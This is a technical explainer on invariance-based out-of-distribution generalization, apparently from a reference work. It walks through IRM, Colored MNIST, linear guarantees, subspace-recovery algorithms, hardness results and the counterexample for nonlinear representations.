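# Does invariance-based theory of out-of-distribution generalization extend from linear models to nonlinear neural networks?

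## Learning from several environments: the problem and the terms

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is a machine learning model's ability to predict well on data that differ systematically from its training data. Most learning theory covers the easier case in which training and test examples come from the same distribution. Invariance-based learning is a family of methods for the harder case. These methods use data gathered under several conditions to look for input features whose relation to the label stays the same in every condition. They then build a predictor on those features alone, in the hope that the relation will also hold under new conditions. The best-known guarantees for these methods concern linear models, but the systems that most need them, such as image classifiers, are nonlinear neural networks.

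The usual illustration of the problem comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), where a commercial image tagger found the cow in a photograph of an Alpine pasture but missed one on a beach. Beery and colleagues also measured the effect with photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at 20 sites in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on images from some of the sites misidentified 19% of the animal images from those sites and 41% of the images from new sites, although much the same species live at all the sites.

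*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned the cow example into a thought experiment that much later work repeats. If most training pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, a network can reach a low training error by telling green landscapes from beige ones. It will then fail on a cow standing on sand.

### Environments and risk

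An environment, written e, is one source or condition of data collection, with its own joint distribution of inputs X^e and labels Y^e. In the cow example, the environments might be two countries, with green backgrounds in 80% of the cow pictures from one and 90% from the other. The number of environments seen in training is E, here 2. The difference between 80% and 90% is useful because it shows that the link between cows and grass varies. Ordinary practice discards this information by mixing data from different environments. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, whose makers mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other.

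Write R^e(g) for the risk of a predictor g in environment e, meaning its expected loss there. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training: it minimizes the average loss on the pooled training data and takes no account of which environment an example came from. The OOD risk is a different quantity,

R^OOD(g) = max R^e(g), over every environment e that could occur, seen or unseen.

In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends the 2019 paper, Arjovsky (2021) concedes that ERM is close to the best available method if future environments are random draws from the same source as the training ones, only average performance counts, and nothing else is known about the problem. This concession does not cover the maximum, which measures the worst case over environments. For example, two countries where 80% and 90% of cows are on grass are a poor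 guide to a third where only 5% are.

Minimizing the largest risk among the training environments does not help either. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that, under standard technical conditions, the solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. Such a method interpolates between the training environments, whereas recognizing a cow on a beach requires extrapolation.

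Extrapolation needs an assumption about what stays fixed. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, put it in a form that many later papers share. Behind each input x lie hidden features of two kinds. The invariant features z_c have the same relation to the label in every environment, as the shape of a cow does. The environmental features z_e, which have d_e dimensions, have a relation to the label that changes between environments, as the background does. A mixing function f turns both into the input that the learner sees:

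x = f(z_c, z_e).

Many researchers call z_e "spurious features". Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word "spurious" because a feature caused by the label has a real connection to the label, even if the strength of that connection varies. The goal is to learn the optimal invariant predictor, which is the best predictor that uses all the invariant features and no environmental ones. It is usually not the most accurate predictor in any one environment, because environmental features are informative about the label there.

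### Invariant Risk Minimization

The learner does not observe z_c and z_e separately, so it has to find the invariant features itself. Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues developed from an earlier statistical method called invariant causal prediction, splits the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ maps the input to features, and a classifier w, the last layer, maps those features to a prediction. (The name "classifier" covers regression too.) IRM is then the problem

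minimize Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: w minimizes R^e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every training environment e.

The sum is the ordinary training objective. The constraint is that, with Φ fixed, refitting the last layer to any single environment cannot improve the predictions there. If Φ passes on the background, the best last layer for the 80% country differs from the best one for the 90% country, so the constraint rules Φ out.

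For the two most common losses the constraint has a plain statistical meaning. Under squared loss, the best prediction from a feature value v is the expected label given that value. Under logistic loss with two classes it is the log-odds of the label, which the expected label determines. One classifier can therefore be optimal everywhere only if the expected labels agree:

𝔼[Y^e | Φ(X^e) = v] is the same in every training environment e.

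*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives a full proof of the equivalence. Two of its conditions matter for nonlinear models. First, the agreement has to hold only at values v that both environments can produce, that is, where their supports overlap, so it holds trivially if a representation sends the two environments to entirely separate sets of values. Second, w must range over all functions, not only linear ones.

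As stated, IRM is hard to solve, because each constraint is itself an optimization problem. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

minimize Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Φ produces the prediction directly, and the classifier only multiplies it by w = 1. The term R^e(Φ) is the usual risk in environment e. The gradient measures how fast that risk would change if all predictions were scaled slightly up or down. If the gradient is zero, w = 1 is already optimal among scalar multipliers in that environment. Adding the squared gradient to the objective turns the constraint into a penalty with strength λ. With λ = 0 the objective is ERM, and as λ grows the penalty approaches a hard constraint.

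Fixing w restricts the model less than it seems to, because one can always move a rescaling from the last layer into Φ without changing the predictor. If w were free, one could also drive the penalty towards zero without changing any prediction, by shrinking Φ and enlarging w to compensate. But a fixed scalar w rules out any test against nonlinear classifiers.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, a small image problem on which ERM and IRM should learn different predictors. They made it from the grayscale digits of MNIST as follows.

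1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the model must predict.
3. Choose a colour that matches the final label (red for 1, green for 0), except that with some probability it disagrees. That probability is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment.

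The digit's shape is the invariant feature and the colour is the environmental one. A guess from shape alone is right 75% of the time in all three environments. A guess from colour alone is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

ERM relies on colour, even when shape is also available, because colour is the better signal in both training environments. When shape and colour point to different labels, colour gives the correct one for about 65% of images in the pooled training data (with the two environments equally large). A predictor that weighs both signals correctly therefore always chooses the label indicated by colour. Its accuracy is 85% in training and 10% at test, and neither more data nor a larger network changes this.

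ERM fails on Colored MNIST because of its objective, but the cow problem has a different cause. Arjovsky points out in the thesis that the shape of a cow predicts the label perfectly while grass predicts it only 80% or 90% of the time, so ERM with unlimited data from a broad enough range of pictures would learn shape. If real networks rely on grass anyway, the causes are limited data and overparameterized models, which have enough parameters to fit every training example in many different ways, so the result depends on which of these solutions training reaches.

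The IRMv1 penalty, by contrast, distinguishes shape from colour. Suppose label, shape and colour are coded as +1 or −1 and the loss is the squared loss ½(prediction − label)². Kamath and colleagues write the gradient for this loss as the expected value of (Φ(X) − Y)·Φ(X), where Φ(X) is the prediction and Y is the label. If the prediction is c times the colour, the gradient is c(c − 0.6) in the environment with disagreement rate 0.2 and c(c − 0.8) in the environment with disagreement rate 0.1. Only c = 0 makes both gradients zero. If the prediction is c times the shape, the gradient is c(c − 0.5) in both environments, so it is also zero at c = 0.5. A predictor with c = 0 ignores the image but has zero penalty, and only the risk term excludes it.

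### Three places where nonlinearity enters

The word "nonlinear" can refer to three different objects in this setup, and the literature often blurs them.

The mixing function f generates the inputs from hidden features and is not part of the learner's model. It is linear if every coordinate of the input is a weighted sum of those features. For photographs of handwritten digits, f is nonlinear, because whether a given pixel is dark depends on the digit, its position and the handwriting in ways no weighted sum captures. In Colored MNIST, f turns a digit class and a colour into a coloured image.

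The learner chooses the representation Φ, which has to undo f at least far enough to isolate z_c. A matrix can do this if f is linear and loses no information, but generally not if f is nonlinear, in which case practitioners use a neural network. The main difficulty for theory is that a neural network is flexible enough to satisfy the constraint on the training environments in many ways that have nothing to do with z_c.

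Even in a deep network, the classifier w is normally a linear last layer, and in IRMv1 it is fixed at the number 1. The definition of invariance, however, compares w with all possible classifiers. Kamath and colleagues note that earlier work often used the names IRM and IRMv1 interchangeably, although the two can behave very differently. The penalty is difficult to extend to nonlinear classifiers. A zero gradient guarantees an optimum if the loss is convex in w, as it is for a linear w with squared or logistic loss, but for a nonlinear w it may mark only a saddle point. In his thesis, Arjovsky called the search for suitable algorithms "a completely open research problem".

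Results called "nonlinear" can therefore concern quite different settings. For example, in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) argue that earlier guarantees require both the representation and the classifier to be linear, and propose a method that allows both to be nonlinear. The main settings compare as follows.

| Setting | Mixing function f | Representation Φ | Classifier w |
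|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues | linear | linear | linear |
| Counterexample of Rosenfeld and colleagues | any function that loses no information | nonlinear | linear |
| Two-feature analysis of Kamath and colleagues | none (features observed directly) | any function | scalar, compared with any function |
| Method of Lu and colleagues | nonlinear | nonlinear | nonlinear |
| Image network trained with IRMv1 | nonlinear | nonlinear | fixed at 1 |

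### The question left open in 2019

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that when f, Φ and w are all linear, invariance across enough sufficiently varied training environments implies invariance across all environments. The proof counts degrees of freedom. Each environment adds equations that an invariant predictor must satisfy, and with enough equations only the truly invariant predictors remain. The environments must not be redundant, a condition called general position, and they showed that almost every choice of linear environments meets it. The same counting ought to work for a nonlinear Φ, but they reported that they could not formulate a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it holds almost everywhere, and left this for future work.

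Arjovsky's thesis goes a little further. It defines a nonlinear version of general position and proves that if Φ has q adjustable parameters and p outputs, more than q/p environments that meet this condition are enough. Arjovsky could not show that the condition usually holds, and described the theorem as mostly illustrative. The theorem would also require more than 10,000 environments for a modest network with a million parameters and a hundred output features. But the thesis also proves that two environments almost always suffice, however flexible Φ is, for a family of problems that includes Colored MNIST. That proof relies on the family's simple structure, which has a discrete hidden cause, a two-valued environmental feature and an invertible f. It also requires the expected labels to agree fully across environments, which is more than IRMv1 enforces.

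The question is under what assumptions invariance across a few training environments still yields a low OOD risk when f, Φ or w is nonlinear, and whether networks trained in the ordinary way learn the predictors that such a theory describes. It remains open in general, but particular cases have been settled, some positively and others negatively. Practice has not settled it either. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) observe that objectives built on the same invariance principle can behave very differently, and that it is hard to tell from their formulas what a model will learn as the penalty grows stronger.

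## What has been proved for linear models

Invariance-based learning grew out of causal statistics, where the analyst has already measured the variables that might explain the label. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that some subset of those variables determines the label through one linear equation, with the same coefficients and noise distribution in every environment. The direct causes of the label form such a subset as long as no environment interferes with the label itself. Their method, invariant causal prediction, regresses the label on each subset of the variables and rejects the subset if the coefficients or residuals differ significantly between environments. It returns the variables that all the surviving subsets share. If each test rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95%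 all the returned variables belong to the true subset, however few or similar the environments are.

The method can satisfy this guarantee while missing direct causes. With a single environment, the empty subset is not ruled out, so the method returns nothing. Peters and colleagues proved that in linear Gaussian models, every direct cause can be identified from data that include a separate intervention on each variable other than the label. They also proved that one intervention is enough for some causal structures. The method cannot handle photographs, because no single pixel is a cause of the label "cow" and the number of subsets to test doubles with each additional variable.

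### Regression: Theorem 9 and general position

In Theorem 9, Arjovsky and colleagues consider a learner that does not observe the causes z_c directly. The label is Y^e = γ·z_c + ε^e, where the noise ε^e has mean zero and is independent of z_c. The learner sees only x = S(z_c, z_e), where S is an unknown matrix, but some linear map recovers z_c from x. The environmental features z_e may depend on z_c and on the noise in any way, and this dependence may differ between environments. Ordinary regression on x can therefore fail in a new environment, because it uses z_e to predict the noise and that relationship may not hold there.

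*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from earlier work that shows why two environments may be too few. A cause x₁ has variance ½, and the label is x₁ plus noise of variance ½. An effect x₂ equals s times the label plus noise of variance 1, with s = ½ in one environment and s = 2 in the other. The best coefficient for predicting the label from x₂ alone is s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 in both environments. So x₂ satisfies the IRM constraint even though s differs fourfold between them. Its mean squared error is 0.8 in one environment and 0.2 in the other, an average of 0.5. The cause x₁ also has an error of 0.5, so the IRM objective is the same for both predictors. In a third environment with any other value of s, the best coefficient for x₂ is different, so x₂ no longer satisfies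 the constraint.

General position extends this requirement of sufficient variety to any number of dimensions. Let d be the number of input coordinates, v the coefficients of a candidate predictor, v* the coefficients of the true invariant predictor, and u = v − v* the difference. Under squared loss, the last layer is optimal in environment e exactly when

Φ q_e = 0, where q_e = 𝔼[X^e X^eᵀ] u − 𝔼[X^e ε^e].

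The representation must therefore send every vector q_e to zero. A matrix Φ of rank r sends only a (d − r)-dimensional subspace to zero. The environments lie in linear general position of degree r if there are enough of them and, for every non-zero u, the vectors q_e span more than d − r dimensions. Under that condition, a Φ of rank r can satisfy the constraint only if u = 0, so the candidate is the invariant predictor.

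The required number of environments comes from counting equations and unknowns. The first d − r vectors q_e can fill the set that Φ sends to zero. Each further vector must satisfy r equations to lie in the same set, so E environments impose r(E − d + r) equations on the d entries of u. The equations outnumber the unknowns when

E > d − r + d/r.

With 100 input coordinates, a representation of rank 50 needs more than 52 environments, and one of rank 1 needs more than 199.

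Rosenfeld and colleagues pointed out that nothing in the IRM objective controls the rank r and no result connects r to the objective's solution, so the theorem motivates IRM but guarantees nothing about its minimizer. The number of environments in the theorem is also very large for images. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 coordinates. If 300 hidden features generate the images, a useful representation has rank at most 300, and at that rank the formula gives 29,800 environments. The theorem also has no converse, so it does not settle what IRM does with fewer environments. Arjovsky and colleagues called the result pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments.

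### Classification: the latent Gaussian model

To analyse the minimizer itself, Rosenfeld and colleagues specified a complete model of a two-class problem:

y = +1 with probability η, and −1 otherwise;

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c² I) and z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I).

Here N(m, σ² I) is a normal distribution with mean m and independent coordinates of variance σ², and the mixing function f again turns the features into x. The quantities η, μ_c, σ_c and f are the same everywhere, while the mean μ_e and the variance σ_e² of the environmental features change with the environment. Given all the features, the log-odds of the label in environment e are

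(2μ_c/σ_c²)·z_c + (2μ_e/σ_e²)·z_e + log(η/(1 − η)).

The optimal invariant predictor keeps the terms in z_c and η and drops the term in z_e, whose coefficient varies.

Theorem 5.1 of the paper covers the case where f and Φ are both linear, so Φ(x) = A z_c + B z_e for some matrices A and B. The outcome depends on whether there are more training environments than environmental features.

- If E > d_e, and the means and variances of the environments are not degenerate, every representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier has B = 0. The optimal invariant predictor is then the solution of IRM.
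- If E ≤ d_e, and the environmental means are linearly independent, some representation with B ≠ 0 satisfies the constraint and has a strictly lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor. The solution of IRM then relies on environmental features.

The proof of the negative half constructs the misleading representation by finding a unit vector p such that p·μ_e = c·σ_e² in every training environment, with the same constant c. This is a system of E linear equations in d_e unknowns, and it has a solution when E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent. The feature p·z_e then has class means ±cσ_e² and variance σ_e², so it adds 2c·(p·z_e) to the log-odds in every training environment. The classifier can therefore stay the same across these environments, and the extra feature improves its predictions. Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that p·z_e without any invariant feature can satisfy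 the invariance constraint and still be more accurate than the optimal invariant predictor. This happens in every environment where c·σ_e exceeds the signal-to-noise ratio ‖μ_c‖/σ_c of the invariant features and the classes are not too unbalanced.

The positive half uses the same kind of counting argument as Theorem 9. Each environment removes one misleading direction, so none remain when there are more than d_e environments. The argument requires Φ to be a matrix, which applies the same linear map to every input, and it fails for nonlinear representations.

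Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold in a simulation with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy, and adding the environmental features raised this to 99.8% on data like the training data. For the test, they reversed the sign of the environmental means. With up to six environments, IRM failed this test about as badly as ERM, except for an occasional successful run at exactly six. With more than six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor, but training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they carefully tuned the penalty strength and learning rate.

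### A worked example

In one example, the classes are equally common, and there are one invariant feature with mean y and two environmental features, each with variance 1. The environmental mean μ_e is (2, 0) in one training environment and (0, 2) in the other, so E = d_e = 2.

The optimal invariant predictor outputs the sign of z_c. Its accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable is below 1, which is 84%.

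The direction p = (1, 1)/√2 has product √2 with both environmental means, so p·z_e has the same distribution, given the label, in both environments. It therefore cannot be distinguished from an invariant feature using these data. The best classifier that uses p·z_e and z_c outputs the sign of the sum of all three features. Given the label, that sum has mean 3y and variance 3 in each environment, so the accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable is below 3/√3 ≈ 1.73, or 96%. ERM with a linear model learns the same predictor, because the two environments are mirror images and the pooled data give the two environmental features equal weight. This predictor minimizes the pooled training risk and also meets the IRM constraint, so IRM gives the same solution as ERM.

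If the next environment has mean (−2, −2), the sum has mean y − 4y = −3y and its accuracy falls to 4%, while the invariant predictor's accuracy stays at 84%.

A third training environment with mean (2, 2) prevents this. The best weight on the sum of the two environmental features is 2 in each of the original environments but 4 in the new one, so no single classifier that uses this sum is optimal in all three. No other direction works either. With equal variances, one classifier can be optimal everywhere only if B μ_e is the same vector b in every environment. Since (2, 2) = (2, 0) + (0, 2), this requires b = 2b, so b = 0 and B = 0.

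The new environment must also be different enough. For example, a third mean at (1, 1) lies on the line through (2, 0) and (0, 2), so its product with p is again √2 and the misleading direction remains. Assuming general position rules out such cases.

When the variances differ, the threshold is one environment too low. Take a single environmental feature whose mean and variance are both 1 in one environment and both 2 in another. It contributes 2z_e to the log-odds in both environments, so it satisfies the constraint although E = 2 exceeds d_e = 1. Changing the second mean from 2 to 2.1 does not fix this. If z_c again has mean y and variance 1, the combination 1.748 z_c + 2.2 z_e then meets the constraint. The theorem's non-degeneracy conditions exclude these cases, but the condition on the variances can never hold with exactly d_e + 1 environments. That many means satisfy only one linear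 relation, so the ratio that the condition requires to vary has the same value in every environment. With d_e + 2 environments in generic position, the proof works for unequal variances.

### Classification needs overlapping supports

Theorem 9 puts no limit on the values that the invariant features may take in a new environment, because a linear equation that holds in one range holds in every range. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved that linear classification does need a limit. In their model, the label records which side of a hyperplane the invariant features z_c fall on, and random noise flips it with a fixed probability. If z_c is bounded in the training data and there is an empty gap around the hyperplane, many slightly tilted hyperplanes also pass through the gap and agree with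 the true one on every training example. The examples in a new environment may lie where these hyperplanes disagree, so no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error, however many training environments it has. A guarantee therefore requires support overlap, which means that the invariant features in new environments take only values that occurred in training.

This does not contradict the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Their model uses normal distributions, which can produce any value, so all supports overlap completely.

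Overlap of the invariant features alone is still not enough for IRM. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate this with two bits. The label equals the invariant bit, and the environmental bit agrees with the label more than half of the time, at a rate that varies between environments. Suppose a classifier gives weight 1 to the invariant bit and weight 0.5 to the environmental bit, and predicts 1 if the weighted sum exceeds 0.75. It classifies all four combinations of bits correctly, so it is optimal in every possible training environment, and even infinitely many environments would not exclude it. But if the environmental feature takes the value −2 in a new environment, the classifier mislabels examples with label 1.

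The failure occurs because the invariant feature is fully informative, meaning that once it is known, the environmental feature gives no further information about the label. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most data labelled by people are of this kind, since people label the animal and ignore the background. Colored MNIST is different because its colours depend on the noisy label and so give information about it that shape does not. For fully informative, cleanly separated invariant features with overlapping support, Ahuja and colleagues proved that ERM succeeds, making IRM unnecessary, if the invariant and environmental features jointly stay within their training support, and that both methods fail if the environmental features leave their training range.

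As a remedy, they propose an information bottleneck, which selects the predictor whose representation has the lowest entropy among those that are accurate and invariant. In the two-bit example, the invariant bit alone allows perfect prediction and has an entropy of one bit, while both bits together have more, so the bottleneck selects the invariant bit. In practice, the method adds a penalty on the variance of the model's output to IRMv1. The combined method solves the fully informative classification problem if the environmental features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded noise. It also keeps IRM's guarantee for regression when there are more than 2d environments, which is enough for a representation of any rank.

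The bottleneck cannot replace the invariance constraint. If the label depends on two invariant bits and noise, a single environmental bit that tracks the label may predict it better and have lower entropy, so training with the bottleneck alone would select that bit. Combining the two was less reliable in experiments than in theory. On one simulated linear classification problem with three environments, ERM and IRM had error rates of 42% and 45%, while the bottleneck made no errors with or without the invariance penalty. With six environments, the error rate was 43% for the combined method and 2% for the bottleneck without the penalty.

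### Algorithms that need fewer environments

IRM and similar objectives require more than d_e environments, but other algorithms can do better on the same data. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) uses the latent Gaussian model with linear mixing, x = S_c z_c + S_e z_e. The average input of class +1 in environment e is S_c μ_c + S_e μ_e. Only the second term changes between environments, so the averages differ only in environmental directions. The paper's algorithm, ISR-Mean (for invariant-feature subspace recovery), computes these averages, uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which they do not vary, projects the data onto those directions and trains an ordinary linear classifier there. In the worked example with three environments, the averages are (1, 2, 0), (1, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 2). All three lie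 in the plane where the first coordinate is 1, and the direction perpendicular to that plane is the invariant feature.

ISR-Mean needs d_e + 1 environments and, unlike IRM, requires no condition on the variances. It also avoids IRM's non-convex optimization, so it reliably reaches its optimum.

A second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares the covariance of the input within a class across environments. This covariance is σ_c² S_c S_cᵀ + σ_e² S_e S_eᵀ. Subtracting one environment's covariance from another's cancels the invariant part and leaves a multiple of S_e S_eᵀ, which gives all the environmental directions at once. Two environments are therefore enough for any d_e, if their variances differ. In the one-feature case above, with variances 1 and 2, the IRM constraint allows a predictor to use the environmental feature, but ISR-Cov removes it.

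*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) extended the use of averages to problems with k classes. Each class supplies its own average in each environment, so about d_e/k + 1 environments suffice if the averages vary enough. The regression version needs d_e + 1. All these algorithms assume linear mixing, so they do not apply directly to images, although one can run them on the features of a trained network.

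ISR-Cov depends on a special feature of the model, namely that the variance of all environmental features changes by a common factor. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, allow the covariance of the environmental features to be an arbitrary matrix plus a random perturbation in each environment. Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. Take a batch of training environments that no earlier round has used.
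2. Find the largest set of perpendicular directions along which the covariances within each class agree across the batch, and project the data onto them.
3. Repeat until only as many directions remain as there are invariant features, then train a linear classifier on them.

A misleading direction may match by chance within one batch, but it is unlikely to match again in a fresh one. With high probability, each round removes at least about half of the remaining environmental dimensions and none of the invariant ones, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d_e. Chen and colleagues also proved that, in the same model, some purely environmental feature still satisfies the IRM constraint when there are d_e or fewer environments. They showed that in some cases a linear classifier that does well in training does no better than chance once the environmental means change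 sign. In a simulation with 3 invariant features, 32 environmental features and between 3 and 15 environments, their method had the highest test accuracy at every number of environments.

| Method | Problem | Environments that suffice | Main further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM (Theorem 9) | regression, hidden linear features | more than d − r + d/r | general position; Φ has rank r |
| IRM (Theorem 5.1) | two classes, latent Gaussian model | d_e + 1, or d_e + 2 if variances differ | generic means and variances |
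| ISR-Mean | two classes, latent Gaussian model | d_e + 1 | means in general position |
| ISR-Cov | two classes, latent Gaussian model | 2 | the two variances differ |
| ISR for k classes | k classes, Gaussian features | about d_e/k + 1 | varied means across classes |
| Iterative Feature Matching | two classes, randomly perturbed covariances | on the order of log d_e | number of invariant features known |

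The smaller counts come from a stronger assumption about what stays the same across environments. IRM requires only that the expected label, given the invariant features, is the same in every environment. The matching algorithms for classification also require the distribution of the invariant features, given the label, to be the same. This second condition can fail when IRM's condition holds. In a regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the cause of the label has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another, while its regression coefficient is 1 in both. A method that keeps only features with matching distributions would discard this cause. For linear data, the number of environments needed therefore depends as much on which kind of invariance holds as on the number of environmental features.

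### The cost of searching for invariance

Computing time can be a harder constraint than the number of environments. Gu and colleagues studied a simplified version of the problem that invariant causal prediction addresses. Given the exact covariances among the measured variables, and between them and the label, in each of two environments, the task is to decide whether some non-empty subset of the variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would also provide efficient algorithms for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

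The proof translates 3SAT, the standard task of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, into the regression problem. Each invariant subset corresponds to one satisfying choice. The problem stays hard (under a slightly weaker, randomized notion of NP-hardness) even when the covariances determine the best invariant subset, and also when every non-invariant subset gives clearly different predictions in the two environments. Requiring the whole distribution of the residuals to match, as Peters and colleagues do, does not make it easier.

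Gu and colleagues compare invariant prediction with sparse regression, in which only a few variables matter. Finding exactly the right variables is computationally hard in both problems, but fast approximate methods for sparse regression still predict well. If NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, as most computer scientists believe, the error of every fast method for invariant prediction can, in the worst case, shrink arbitrarily slowly as data accumulate.

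The result concerns subsets of measured variables, whereas IRM may use any matrix as its representation, so it does not directly settle how hard linear IRM is. It also concerns only the worst case. Subspace recovery and iterative feature matching run quickly because, under their models, the environmental directions can be detected from averages or covariances. Gu and colleagues propose a fast estimator that penalizes each variable according to how much including it makes predictions vary between environments. This estimator recovers the invariant coefficients under additional structural assumptions. Without some such assumption, the exhaustive search in invariant causal prediction is probably close to the best any algorithm can do.

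## The main counterexample for nonlinear representations

The linear guarantees work by counting equations against the limited number of entries in a matrix Φ. A general nonlinear Φ has no comparable limit, and in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded that the counting intuition is "simply wrong" outside the linear case. Their main evidence is Theorem 6.1, which shows that, for any number of training environments, some representation appears invariant on practically all the training data but gives the same predictions as ERM in a sufficiently distant environment.

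The setting is again the latent Gaussian model, with unlimited data from each environment. The mixing function f may now be any function that loses no information, and the representation Φ may be any function, but the classifier is still linear. Because Φ can undo f and then work on z_c and z_e directly, the form of f doesn't affect the result.

### The construction

In environment e, the environmental features of examples with label +1 cluster around the mean μ_e, and those of examples with label −1 cluster around −μ_e. Rosenfeld and colleagues place a ball of radius √(ε·σ_e²·d_e) around each of these 2E points, where ε is a chosen number greater than 1. The representation is then

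Φ(x) = (z_c, 0) if z_e lies in any of the balls, and Φ(x) = (z_c, z_e) otherwise.

A single linear classifier acts on this output. Its weights on z_c and its constant term are those of the optimal invariant predictor, and its weights on z_e minimize the average training risk given those values. Inside the balls the environmental entries are zero, so the classifier makes exactly the optimal invariant prediction. Outside them it uses all the features, as ERM would.

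In high dimensions the balls contain nearly all the training data. The squared distance of an example from its mean is a sum of d_e independent terms that average σ_e² each, so it is usually close to σ_e²·d_e. With 100 environmental features of variance 1, the squared distance averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14. At ε = 2 the ball extends to a squared distance of 200, seven standard deviations above the average.

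### Four claims and their conditions

For variances equal to 1, write p = exp(−d_e·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8). The theorem makes four claims about the constructed predictor.

- **Small penalty.** The squared gradient of the risk with respect to the last layer, averaged over the training environments, is at most of order p²·(d_e + the average of ‖μ_e‖²). This needs only the Gaussian model and an unrestricted Φ.
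- **Agreement with the optimal invariant predictor in training.** The two match on at least a fraction 1 − p of the training distribution, under the same assumptions.
- **Agreement with ERM far away.** Suppose the mean μ_new of a new environment lies at least (√ε + δ)·√d_e from every μ_e and every −μ_e, for some δ > 0. Then the constructed predictor matches the ERM-optimal one on at least a fraction 1 − q of the new data, where q = 2E/(√π·δ)·exp(−δ²).
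- **Failure when correlations reverse.** The error rate in the new environment exceeds 0.975 − q. This needs the distance condition and three more assumptions. ERM's weights on z_e must be reasonably predictive in every training environment. The new mean must be a reversed combination of the training means, μ_new = −Σ α_e μ_e. And the reversal must be strong enough: Σ α_e‖μ_e‖² ≥ (‖μ_c‖²/σ_c² + |β_0|/2 + σ_ERM)/(1 − γ).

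In the last condition, β_0 is the log-odds of the classes, σ_ERM is the standard deviation of ERM's output within a class, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how far ERM's weights fall short of the best weights for a single environment. The paper allows any coefficients α_e, but the proof works only if none of them is negative.

The theorem's penalty uses the gradient with respect to all the last-layer weights, whereas IRMv1 uses only the derivative with respect to one scale factor. That derivative is the inner product of the weight vector with the full gradient, so it is also tiny unless the weights are enormous. The proof also treats the gradient for the weights on z_c as exactly zero. Points outside the balls generally make it nonzero, but it is at most p times the average size of the invariant features, so the penalty remains of order p².

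### The theorem in numbers

As an example, there are 100 environmental features with variance 1, one invariant feature with mean y and variance 1, and ten training environments whose environmental means are all close to (1, …, 1). The classes are equally common, and ε = 2.

Then p = exp(−12.5), or about 4 in a million, which is a loose upper bound. The exact probability that an example falls outside the ball around its own mean is about 1.2 in 100 million, so a training set of a million examples would almost certainly contain none. In that case, the constructed predictor and the optimal invariant predictor give identical outputs, losses and penalties on the training set. In a talk on the paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues called the two "totally indistinguishable" for any sample size that grows only polynomially with d_e. Even with unlimited data, the constants in the proof imply a penalty below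 about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

These numbers are small only when there are many environmental features. With the same ε, the bound p is 0.29 for 10 features, 0.002 for 50 and about 10⁻¹¹ for 200. The theorem is weak when only a few features vary between environments.

The distance condition requires the new mean to lie at least (1.41 + δ)·10 from every training mean and its mirror image. The following table gives this distance and the term q for E = 10.

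| δ | Required distance | q as published | q after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.1 | 17.6 (no information) | 0.000006 |
| 1 | 24.1 | 4.2 (no information) | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| 2 | 34.1 | 0.10 | below 10⁻⁸⁰ |
| 3 | 44.1 | 0.0005 | below 10⁻⁸⁰ |

The correction fixes two errors in the proof in the paper's appendix, which work in opposite directions. To bound the chance that a new example lands in a ball, Rosenfeld and colleagues project the data onto one direction. They overstate the variance along it by a factor of d_e, then use a bound on the normal tail that is too small. The correct term, for equal variances, is 2E times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds δ·√d_e. The published q is still a valid upper bound when d_e is at least 2, but it overstates how much separation the result needs. A distance of 19.1 amounts to a shift of 1.9 standard deviations in every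 feature.

The full version of the theorem allows unequal variances. Distances then scale with σ_e, and q also depends on k, the smallest ratio of a training variance to the new environment's variance: q = 2E/(√(kπ)·δ)·exp(−kδ²). Setting k = 1 gives the simplified formula, so the published values in the table agree with the appendix. If the new environment has a much larger variance, k is small and the guarantee is weaker.

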